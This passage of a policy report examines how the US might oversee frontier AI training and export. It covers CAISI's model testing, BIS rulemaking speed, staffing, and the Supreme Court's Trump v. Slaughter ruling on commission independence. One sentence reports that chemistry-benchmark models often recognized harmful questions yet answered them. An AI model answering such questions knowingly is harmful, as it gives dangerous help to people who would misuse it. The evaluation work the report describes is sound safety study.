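The best argument against a separate body is that it would compete with BIS for the same few people. This is most convincing for hardware, because BIS wants 38 specialized engineers and a new regulator would need some of the same kind to inspect data centers and check chip records. The two agencies might bid against each other, and the one with the higher pay scale might hire away the other's staff. The 2024 Senate bill, S. 5616, would have borrowed staff from BIS.

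A new office in the Commerce Department could also compete with BIS for money, because the same annual bill would fund both. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would cut total funding by $670 million while nearly doubling BIS's budget, so money for a new Commerce office would have to come from a smaller total. A different bill would fund an office in the Energy Department, but that office would still face pressure to cut spending.

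The argument is weaker for the people who would evaluate models. They mostly work at AI companies, universities and testing institutes, and few would think of applying to an export-control bureau. Britain's experience suggests that a body with a clear safety mission can attract some of them for much less than the labs pay. Some of the experienced licensing officials who have left BIS since 2025 might also return to government under different management.

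None of this strictly requires a new agency. Congress could give BIS a special pay scale and a separate AI division. It could also do more to bring in outside experts. A bill introduced in June would create technical advisory committees (Bennet 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). BIS already has such committees, but Reinsch says its leaders have left them dormant, so creating more would achieve little unless they met.

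On staffing alone, it makes sense for BIS to keep its chip engineers and investigators and lend them to the new regulator for inspections, while the regulator recruits mainly people who understand AI models. The regulator would then not have to build a second inspection force, and might need closer to 130 people than 165. But it would depend on BIS's priorities, and a data-center inspection would probably be delayed if BIS needed its investigators for a smuggling case.

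## The Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a link between testing and export controls

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, already has people who can test frontier models. Another Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can restrict a model's export. If the two worked well together, Congress might not need a new regulator to test models and control their export.

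### A small office on its third name

The Biden administration created the center in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its work towards national security and competition with China. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Nearly all the agreements, letters and bills about it still use the name CAISI.

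The Center for AI Standards and Innovation lost two directors between April and July 2026. The administration hired one in April and fired that person within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported. The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director.

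Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. At the $400,000 to $500,000 per post assumed in the last section, that would pay for 20 to 25 people and leave nothing for renting chips. NIST may lend it staff or money from other programs, but it is a tiny office, and the Associated Press reports that staff have been leaving.

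No statute establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary can rename it or change its priorities without asking Congress, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025. The center relies on NIST's general authority to do research and develop voluntary standards, and on agreements that companies choose to sign.

### From a developer's servers to an export control

A developer with a model nearly ready for release can show it to the government in two ways, only one of which leads directly to CAISI.

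The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024, and on May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the center had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The May agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

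Testers need access to a model both with and without its safeguards. Removing the safeguards helps because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents gives a tester little idea of what it knows about them. But testing that version can't show whether the public version's safeguards would hold, which was the point in dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with the center, is one example of the center's work. Its 600 questions have both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale keeps them private so that developers can't train models on the answers. Scale ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the questions right. The best got about two-thirds. The models often recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. A score like this helps testers estimate how much a model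 would help a novice, but someone else has to decide whether that much help justifies an export control.

The second way is the voluntary review under the June 2 executive order. Much of the order concerns defending computer networks, which may explain why the Treasury leads parts of it, including a clearinghouse for software flaws. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly build the classified test of models' hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the government can examine it for up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners, whom the developer can help choose.

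BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed version also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the three lead agencies must consult. This role is modest, since the secretary takes part through the director of NIST and the order never mentions CAISI. The NSA director must consult a shorter list of officials when deciding which models qualify, and Commerce is not on it.

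Outsiders know little about how the review works. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for records of the review. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

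CAISI reports its results to the director of NIST, while BIS is led by its own under secretary. The two chains of command meet only at the Secretary of Commerce. No published rule sets a score at which BIS must act, or gives the developer a right to see the evidence before BIS acts.

The June order against Anthropic is the only public case in which this path ended in an export control on a model. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic gave the government a preview of the model shortly after the president signed his order, and worked with officials to reduce the risks. By that account, the government had the preview for at most a week before the model's release on June 9. The testing process in the president's order wasn't due until August 1. Lutnick's letter arrived three days after the release.

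According to S&P Global, Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, a job he said belonged to CAISI, and "wasn't based on a phone call". His account leaves open whether CAISI missed the flaw during the preview, or saw it and thought it tolerable until Amazon's researchers reported it. Commerce has published nothing that would answer this.

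The administration can also act without BIS. Later in June, according to press reports cited by HSF Kramer, it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with approved organizations while officials evaluated security concerns. Such a request can delay a model much as a licence requirement would, but it leaves a court with very little to review.

### What the tests of Chinese models told export officials

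CAISI has also tested Chinese models, which it can do without their developers' help because anyone can download them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes it as the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones, and as a sign of growing depth in China's AI sector. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier by about eight months.

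These results are hard to translate into a policy on chips. Lutnick took the first DeepSeek study as proof of American strength and wrote that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, 2025). The think tank FDD (2025) concluded from the same study that the chip controls were insufficient, because DeepSeek had improved so much under American pressure. Both readings fit the data. A gap might mean that the controls are working, and fast progress might mean that chips are getting past them or that Chinese engineers are good at doing more with less.

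To tell these apart, an official would need to know how many chips the Chinese developer used and where it got them. In August 2025 Senator Young's office (2025) sent Lutnick a letter asking for any findings on how Chinese open-source models might have improperly accessed export-controlled chips, and how he planned to use CAISI. But benchmarking a model doesn't reveal which chips trained it, so the findings on chips would have to come from BIS's investigators or from intelligence.

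The evaluations are more useful for deciding whether to control an American model. One possible standard, described earlier, is whether a model would let an adversary do more than existing models already allow. Testing the best model that anyone can download provides the baseline. If the lag is eight months, controlling an American model might delay a rival from gaining an ability by about that long. This estimate is rough because the lag is an average over many benchmarks, and the gap in hacking could be wider or narrower.

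CAISI has stopped publishing such results. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let the center publish where possible and to have it work alongside the NSA. Congress began asking questions in August. In November, ABC News carried a report that publication had not resumed.

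### What the center lacks for compute oversight

CAISI has none of the five powers set out at the beginning in a form that binds companies. It cannot make anyone submit a model or hand over training logs, and it cannot find out about a training run that a developer chooses not to mention. Its agreements cover models and little of the hardware behind them, so it has no record of who holds which chips. It also employs no inspectors who could enter a data center.

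Most of the center's testing also comes late, because a model is usually not worth testing until the developer has done most of the computing. If the center's testers find something alarming, they can only recommend that someone else act. The June order allows a developer to approach the government about a model still in development, but the developer decides when.

CAISI also lacks a permanent statute. The Obernolte bill, which the House Science Committee advanced unanimously in June, would provide one and rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name, with the same initials. Roll Call reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment raising it to $100 million, then withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew the right amount. He also offered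 and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he too wanted more money but didn't want the number to endanger the bill. After the committee vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate before this Congress ends in January.

An authorization only permits Congress to spend the money, and a separate appropriations bill has to provide it. Even if fully funded, the center would become permanent but gain no power over chips or training.

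### Can 25 people keep up?

The Institute for Security and Technology argued in its analysis of OpenAI's blueprint that a mandatory test is binding only to the extent that CAISI can keep pace with releases. As a rough estimate, if five frontier labs each submitted four models a year, and each model took six people a month to test, CAISI would need 120 person-months of work a year, or ten full-time testers. Its current budget could probably cover that.

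But labs don't schedule their releases around the center's capacity. If three of them submit models in the same month, the center needs 18 testers at once, and a fourth submission would raise that to 24, nearly as many as it can afford. Under OpenAI's plan, a company could release its model if the center missed the deadline, so testing would be weakest when labs were competing hardest. Doubling the budget to $20 million would pay for 40 to 50 posts and mostly solve this problem, unless testing each model came to require more work, which may well happen.

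The institute also complains that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development, a problem that money won't quickly fix. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop these methods with the companies, whose staff know the models best. That may be the fastest way to get them, but the companies would then help design the tests for their own models. Anthropic's framework from June would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

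### One secretary over both

The practical case for building on CAISI is fairly strong. CAISI has testers, secure working relationships with five major developers, and two years' experience of getting early access to models. Budd's letter calls its experts a "trusted resource" for American developers, and OpenAI wants Congress to give CAISI more money and authority. A new commission would have to negotiate these arrangements again, and until it finished, developers would face two bodies with different tests and possibly different thresholds.

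The structure also lets the government act quickly. If CAISI finds that a model can help an amateur build a weapon, the secretary can tell BIS to act the same day. An independent commission would have to persuade another department to act or have its own power to restrict exports, in which case two agencies would have authority over the same transaction.

The secretary has less control in practice than the organization chart suggests. The NSA director decides which models the June order covers. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices as well. Some people think this closeness to the White House could bring the center more attention and money. It also weakens the argument for one clear line of authority, because the center now seems to have a second boss outside the department.

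The case for this link is mostly about models. For compute oversight, having CAISI and BIS under one secretary would make it easier for an investigator to ask a tester whether a suspicious cluster could have produced a particular model, but it wouldn't help either of them discover that the cluster existed.

### What a developer would rather not hand over

The main worry about linking the center to BIS is that companies will stop being frank with the center. A developer that supplies a model without safeguards also supplies the best possible evidence for restricting that model. If that evidence goes straight to an office that can block foreign sales, the company's lawyers will want to supply as little as possible.

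So far the visible evidence points the other way. After the June order, Anthropic promised the government more early access, and OpenAI still wanted mandatory testing. Kessler's warning that BIS has "tools" for restricting models gives companies a reason to take part. But a company under pressure can deliver its model on time and still leave out a doubtful test result that an engineer would once have mentioned over the phone, and nobody outside would notice.

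The Federal Aviation Administration faced a similar problem in the 1970s. It wanted pilots to report their own mistakes, but they were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976. Congress could separate CAISI from BIS in a similar way, but not completely, because a lab may disclose a danger in a model it is about to sell, while a pilot's report usually describes a danger that has passed. A workable rule might let CAISI keep most of what it learns confidential and require it to send BIS only findings above a stated level of danger, with a copy to the company.

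The other worry is that trade policy will influence the center's evaluations. Lutnick oversees the center while also promoting American AI abroad and deciding which chips China may buy. A secretary could use a finding that a Chinese model is far behind to help sell American systems, or a finding that it is close behind to argue for tighter controls. The center renegotiated its older testing agreements to reflect his directives, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which reproduces the May announcement. None of this shows that anyone has altered a finding. Pressure would more likely affect which models the center tests and which results it releases.

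Publication used to provide some protection because DeepSeek's models are free to download, so any laboratory could rerun a published test and object if the numbers looked wrong. When the results go only to the secretary and the White House, a developer facing an export control has no earlier findings to compare with its own, and neither does a judge. A statute could require CAISI to publish its methods and a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time, with a classified annex for anything dangerous. This requirement would cost little and be worth having even if Congress later gave compute oversight to someone else.

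## How fast each kind of agency can make and change rules

Any law on large training runs would leave many details to the agency in charge, such as how to count compute or what a developer's report must contain. BIS can make binding rules on these details within days of announcing them. A new civilian regulator would normally have to follow a public procedure that often takes years.

### The export-control procedure

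Section 1762(a) of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4821(a)) exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on public notice and comment and on court review. BIS cites this exemption when it changes the rules without first consulting anyone outside government, as in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The next subsection requires the secretary to notify two congressional committees before amending the regulations.

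The remote-access rule of November 2026 is a typical case. Officials drafted it in private. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it on Sunday, November 15, and it took effect that Thursday, when the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, published it. It is an interim final rule, which means that it binds at once and the agency takes comments afterwards. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centers that already sold significant compute to the affected Chinese companies have 90 days from publication to get a licence, a period that ends four weeks after the comment deadline. An operator who thinks the threshold is too low will therefore probably have to apply before finding out whether BIS agrees.

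BIS can also add a foreign company to the Entity List, which names firms that need a licence to receive American goods. A committee of departments decides, and BIS publishes the result without first taking public comment. An is-informed letter is even faster because BIS doesn't have to publish it. The letter to Anthropic in June 2026 gave the company 90 minutes.

### Notice and comment

For most other agencies, section 553 of title 5 of the US Code sets the procedure, and other laws and executive orders add to it:

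1. The staff write a proposed rule, usually with an estimate of its costs and benefits. A White House office may take up to 90 days to review a significant one. Independent commissions used to escape this review, but a February 2025 executive order extended it to them.
2. The agency publishes the proposal (section 553(b)).
3. Anyone may comment (section 553(c)). For a significant rule the agency usually allows 60 days.
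4. The agency answers the important comments, revises the rule and explains its choices. The White House office reviews it again.
5. The agency publishes the final rule and waits at least 30 days before enforcing it (section 553(d)), or 60 days if the rule is economically major.
6. Opponents can sue. Under section 706, a court can strike the rule down if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority.

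If the staff need three months to write the proposal and three more to answer the comments, and the White House takes its full 90 days each time, the rule takes effect after about 450 days, or 15 months. The ECRA exemption saves roughly the last nine of those months, which come after the proposal is public.

Federal agencies often take years to make a rule. In 2009 GAO studied 16 rules that had taken about four years on average, with a range from one year to nearly 14. GAO chose them as case studies rather than at random, but a rule on training runs would probably be as technical and as contested as most of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule for advanced reactors is an especially slow example. Congress ordered it in January 2019, and the commission took nearly six years, until October 2024, to publish a proposal and open the formal comment period, although Congress had given it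 until the end of 2027 to finish the rule.

The FRONTIER Act would give a new under secretary 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing private verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a developer has substantially changed a model. Under the U.S. House version, every regulation must follow section 553, which generally requires public notice and comment. A 60-day comment period would leave four months for the rest of the work, in an office that would still be hiring. The bill sets no penalty for missing the deadline, but someone could sue to force the under secretary to act.

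A delay would affect some duties more than others. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment even if the minimum requirements weren't ready, because the bill itself lists what a framework must cover. But the largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary licensed the first one. If the licensing rule took four years, the verifiers' assessments would start at least five years after enactment.

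An agency can skip the comment period for "good cause" under section 553(b)(B), for example when waiting would endanger the public. Courts read that exception narrowly, so a regulator that relied on it for routine rules would probably lose if challenged.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and published it two days later as an interim final rule. It was the most ambitious compute regulation the United States has written. The law firm Gibson Dunn's guide, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), describes three tiers of countries. In the least restricted tier, the United States and 18 allies could buy chips almost freely. In the most restricted, license applications were presumed denied for Macau and for countries under American arms embargoes, including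 China and Russia.

Most countries fell into a middle tier. Each could expect approval for up to 790 million units of total processing performance over three years, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Requests beyond that faced a presumption of denial. Companies from the top tier could apply for a general authorization to build data centers in the middle tier if they kept at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the top tier and put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. Gibson Dunn knew of no precedent for such location rules in export control. The framework also covered the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more.

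Companies had until May 15 to comply with the main requirements. Gibson Dunn expected the new administration to keep much of the framework and advised clients to prepare. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and write a replacement.

The announcement did not remove the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, where it remained, unenforced, in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). In May 2026, BIS had to remind exporters that its older licence requirements still applied, including those for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. Morrison Foerster said it was also unclear whether the parts of the rule that restated earlier guidance were still valid. In July, Senator Warren complained that BIS had left loopholes by not issuing a replacement, and cited a Politico report that advanced chips might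 be reaching Beijing as a result.

BIS had planned to rescind the rule formally by the end of September 2026 but did so on November 19, 18 months after the announcement, through the remote-access rule. The new rule deleted the control on model weights but kept the worldwide reach of the controls over foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. It replaced the global system of tiers and caps with licences for five more countries and for data centers serving Chinese companies.

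BIS could impose a global licensing system without public comment and abandon it 118 days after publication. It could have removed the rule's text just as quickly but chose to wait 18 months. A rule made quickly can still last, though. The day after publishing the Diffusion Rule, BIS published another interim final rule, requiring chip factories to check their customers. The new administration kept that rule and tightened it in November. Both rules went through the same procedure, but the Diffusion Rule had angered chip companies and several friendly governments.

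A rule made by notice and comment is harder to repeal, because the agency has to go through the same steps again and defend its reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the government's repeal of a car-safety rule because the agency had not adequately explained the repeal. But courts rarely make an agency enforce a rule, so a civilian regulator could also have let the May deadline pass without acting. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by letting state attorneys general who opt in sue developers themselves, for up to $1 million a day, even if federal officials had lost interest.

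### What BIS has done with its speed

The law firm Miller & Chevalier found BIS less active between January 2025 and mid-2026 than in the previous four years. In her July 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren counted four Federal Register updates from BIS that year, which she called the lowest figure in 24 years. The firm's account of the same months includes five rules, so she may have missed one or written before it appeared. Four of the five relaxed controls: those on chips for China, civilian drones, Cambodia and the United Arab Emirates. The fifth moved some gun silencers from the State Department's rules to BIS's.

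BIS issued at least three more rules in November, bringing its total for 2026 to at least eight. One was the remote-access rule, and another added to the Entity List. A third concerned the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS had suspended that rule for a year during trade talks with China, less than two months after publishing it. On November 9, 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it to January 10, 2027.

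The Entity List has grown much more slowly than before. BIS added 463 entries in 2022 and 465 in 2023, according to Warren, but 143 in 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier. Warren found no additions after October 9, 2025. (One of her questions mentions four in 2026, but she apparently confused them with the four rules.) She also cited a Reuters report that the government had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks.

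That changed on November 23, when BIS filed a rule adding the chip buyer Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, according to Revell (2026), *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. The rule listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so the 2026 figure is now at least seven.

Legal procedure had little to do with the delay in the Megaspeed case. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post based on the rule and on a statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, gives the dates. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents made an on-site check of the company and interviewed its chief executive. Commerce added the company to the Entity List 17 months later. BIS did not need proof of a crime, since the rule relies on a "significant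 risk" of diversion and doesn't state that any chips were diverted. The Justice Department had taken over a criminal investigation, which may have been a reason to wait. Secrecy can't have been a reason, because the company already knew it was being investigated.

Political attention seems to have mattered more. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the remote-access rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Megaspeed's listing followed about a week later.

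### Rules and model releases

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 over about the same period. Five months is therefore a fairly generous estimate of the time between important releases by one company. The table shows how many five-month intervals would pass while an agency made a rule.

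| Rule | Time | Five-month intervals |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act regulations, if on time | 6 months | About 1 |
| Notice and comment, on the assumptions above | 15 months | 3 |
| BIS's replacement for the Diffusion Rule | 18 months | Nearly 4 |
| Average of the 16 rules GAO studied | 4 years | Nearly 10 |
| Advanced-reactor rule, up to the proposal | 5 years 9 months | Nearly 14 |

BIS took longer to replace the Diffusion Rule than a fast civilian regulator would need for the full notice-and-comment process, even though BIS held no comment period first. The comparison is slightly unfair because BIS may not have worked on the replacement the whole time. But it suggests that an exemption from notice and comment helps an agency only if its leaders have already decided what they want.

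Even the fastest of these processes is too slow for a rule that lists particular tests or training methods, but it is fast enough for duties that would stay much the same from one model to the next, such as keeping compute records, reporting incidents and letting inspectors in. A sensible statute would put those duties in ordinary rules or in its own text, and give the regulator quicker tools for the rest.

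### Getting both speed and durability

A faster rulemaking procedure would most obviously suit compute thresholds. American drug law already has one for a similar problem. Chemists can alter a banned drug faster than the government can write a rule against the new version, so 21 U.S.C. 811(h) lets the government ban a new substance by temporary order after 30 days' notice. The order lasts two years and can be extended for one more if a permanent rule is under way.

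An AI regulator could have the same power over its threshold, within limits set by Congress. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, as in the earlier example, the regulator could lower the threshold from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^25 after two years. The change would then lapse unless the regulator justified it through notice and comment. The order should exempt training runs that had already started, because otherwise a developer could break the rule halfway through a run. BIS gave itself a related power in November, when the remote-access rule let the commerce secretary add countries to the list of five by designation.

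An order to stop a dangerous run must take effect immediately, but it is hard to decide how soon a judge should review it. Emergency orders under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act bind a developer on delivery. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing before an official whom the secretary may choose, and the secretary has 30 days to decide. The secretary must share the evidence and bears the burden of proof. Except for constitutional claims, a court can step in only after the secretary issues a final order, and it then has 10 days to set a schedule. Even a company that filed every paper on the first possible day could wait about 40 days for a judge to set that schedule, longer than the 32 days the 10^27 run described earlier would take.

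The bill's other protections all leave the decision with the official who issued the order. The secretary can't repeat a provisional order on the same facts, must answer a request to lift an order within 14 days, and must make new findings to renew a final order after 90 days. Federal judges limit emergency orders issued without hearing the other side to 14 days, with one possible extension. A similar limit in the bill would let the government act first and still bring its evidence before a court within two weeks, in a closed session if the evidence was classified.

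Expiry dates could also make interim final rules safer. Congress could let a new regulator issue its first rules as interim final rules that expire after 18 months unless the regulator has finished notice and comment. The Diffusion Rule would then have expired in July 2026 without anyone having to rescind it.

The drawback of an expiry date is that opponents of the rule need only wait for it to lapse, or bargain. The Affiliates Rule had the opposite default, because it would have come back into force if BIS had done nothing. BIS extended the suspension on the last day, which left companies uncertain for two more months. Expiry dates suit emergency orders and temporary thresholds, where the facts are likely to change. They are much less suitable for basic reporting duties, because a regulator that lost its reports for a few months could miss an entire training run.

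## Independence from the president and from industry

A regulator that can halt a training run overnight might do so to help a rival company, or might hold back because the developer has allies in the White House. Advocates of a separate commission expected its members to resist such pressure because the president couldn't dismiss them at will. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that he can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, and its reasoning covers most other commissions.

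### What made a commission independent

Most independent commissions follow the pattern of the FTC, which Congress created in 1914 to police unfair business practices. Five commissioners share its powers and serve seven-year terms that end in different years, so a new president inherits most of them. No more than three may belong to the same party, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The law also let the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a restriction known as removal protection.

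President Franklin Roosevelt ignored that restriction in 1933. He dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, because he wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court sided with the executor. The justices reasoned that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive, so Congress could limit the president's power to remove its members. Congress later used the same design for dozens of agencies.

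### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026.

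Chief Justice John Roberts argued from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. He reasoned that a president needs officers to help carry out the laws and answers to voters for what they do, so he must be able to dismiss any he no longer trusts. Roberts found the same view in the First Congress's 1789 debates and in a 1926 case about a postmaster. He considered the FTC's work executive because the agency writes rules with the force of law, investigates businesses and decides cases against them in-house, and sues in federal court. The Court overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

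Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the founders had disagreed about removal and that Congress had relied on the 1935 decision for 90 years. She also argued that a commission's other safeguards depend on removal protection. Without it, a president can undo party balance by dismissing every commissioner from the other party, cut short any fixed term, or dismiss everyone but the chair.

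Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but warned that a president can now combine the powers of many agencies against one business. A company that survives one agency's investigation might then face a hostile rule from a second agency and prosecution under the regulations of a third. Anthropic has already faced something similar, in separate disputes with the Commerce Department and the Pentagon during 2026.

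The Court did not decide whether Congress can restrict the president's power to remove judges of specialized courts, such as the Tax Court, or officials who hold no executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) also lists the status of "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, as an open question.

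### A frontier AI commission under the same test

A commission that licensed large training runs would have all three powers Roberts listed: it would write rules on how to count compute, decide each company's application and attach conditions, and sue companies that trained without permission. Ordering a company to stop a run would be an even clearer case of executing a law against a private party. Courts would therefore probably strike down the commissioners' protection from removal by the president.

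The commission would probably survive a ruling against its commissioners' protection from removal. In earlier cases, the Supreme Court struck down only the removal protection, so the commissioners would keep their powers, but the president could fire them at will. Congress could instead provide that the licensing powers lapse if a court strikes down the protection, but that would be bad for safety because one successful lawsuit could end compute oversight.

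A weaker body might keep its protection. The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that assist Congress. A board that only tested models and reported its findings to Congress might have only the second kind of power, with another agency doing the licensing and enforcement, but no court has ruled on such a board for AI. The board would have trouble getting access to an unwilling company's models, since forcing the company to comply would probably count as executive power.

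### Why the Federal Reserve exception is unlikely to help

The justices ruled the same day on a case about the Federal Reserve, the central bank. President Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, in August 2025 over alleged false statements on mortgage agreements. A district court let her stay in office while she sued, and the government asked the justices to suspend that order. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court refused by five votes to four.

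Lawyers describe this ruling in different ways. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the Court concluded that the removal was invalid because the president didn't give Cook notice of the reason or a chance to respond, as the Federal Reserve Act requires. Roberts said he was deciding the application on that "narrow" ground. But he also upheld the governors' protection from removal when he answered a dissent by Justice Clarence Thomas, who thought that protection unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) counts this as a holding too. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) goes further and reports a holding that the Federal Reserve is among the bodies that don't exercise executive power.

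The last of these readings seems too broad. Roberts's constitutional argument is that early Congresses kept the First and Second Banks of the United States free of presidential control, and that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the Federal Reserve's constitutional status was "entirely outside the scope of this case", and the government had never disputed it. She has a point about what the Court needed to decide, but five justices endorsed the protection so plainly that lower courts will almost certainly follow them. It remains undecided whether the president can still dismiss Cook after a proper hearing.

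The Federal Reserve's exception depends on what early Congresses did, and none of them created an independent body to license dangerous technology, as an AI commission would. The commission's defenders could argue that control of frontier training, like control of the money supply, is too dangerous to leave to electoral politics. That may be good policy, but it doesn't provide the historical precedent. Congress probably couldn't solve the problem by giving the job to the Federal Reserve. In a footnote, Roberts declined to suggest that Congress could assign the Federal Reserve regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

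### What Congress can still use

The Congressional Research Service lists several ways Congress can still limit a president's influence, including Senate confirmation, quorums and supermajority votes. Fixed criteria, published reasons, fees and an outside technical board would also help.

| Tool | What it protects against | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | Unqualified or blindly loyal appointees | Often months for each vacancy |
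| Quorum, a minimum number of members present | A president who empties the commission and rules through one member | None while enough seats are full; a complete stop otherwise |
| Supermajority vote | Decisions by one party alone | Days or weeks of bargaining, or deadlock |
| Fixed criteria in the statute | Favors and grudges in licensing | Little for each decision, but Congress has to update them |
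| Published reasons | Hidden pressure and decisions without evidence | Days or weeks for each decision |
| Fees from industry | Congress or the White House starving the regulator of money | Almost none |
| Outside technical board | Officials who bury or ignore test results | Weeks, if the regulator has to wait for advice |

Suppose a commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to decide a licence. The majority then needs at least one vote from the minority. If the president dismisses both minority members, the remaining three can't decide a licence until the Senate confirms a fourth member. The president couldn't easily appoint temporary replacements, because the Federal Vacancies Reform Act doesn't allow acting members on most independent commissions.

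If dismissals leave the commission unable to act, the effect depends on the statute's default. If every large run needs a licence, no new large runs can start, and the president has a strong reason to fill the seats. If applications are treated as approved after a deadline, developers can go ahead once it passes, and dismissing two people becomes an easy way to disable the regulator. The default may therefore matter more than the size of the majority. However, a strict default could delay developers for months over a political dispute they had no part in.

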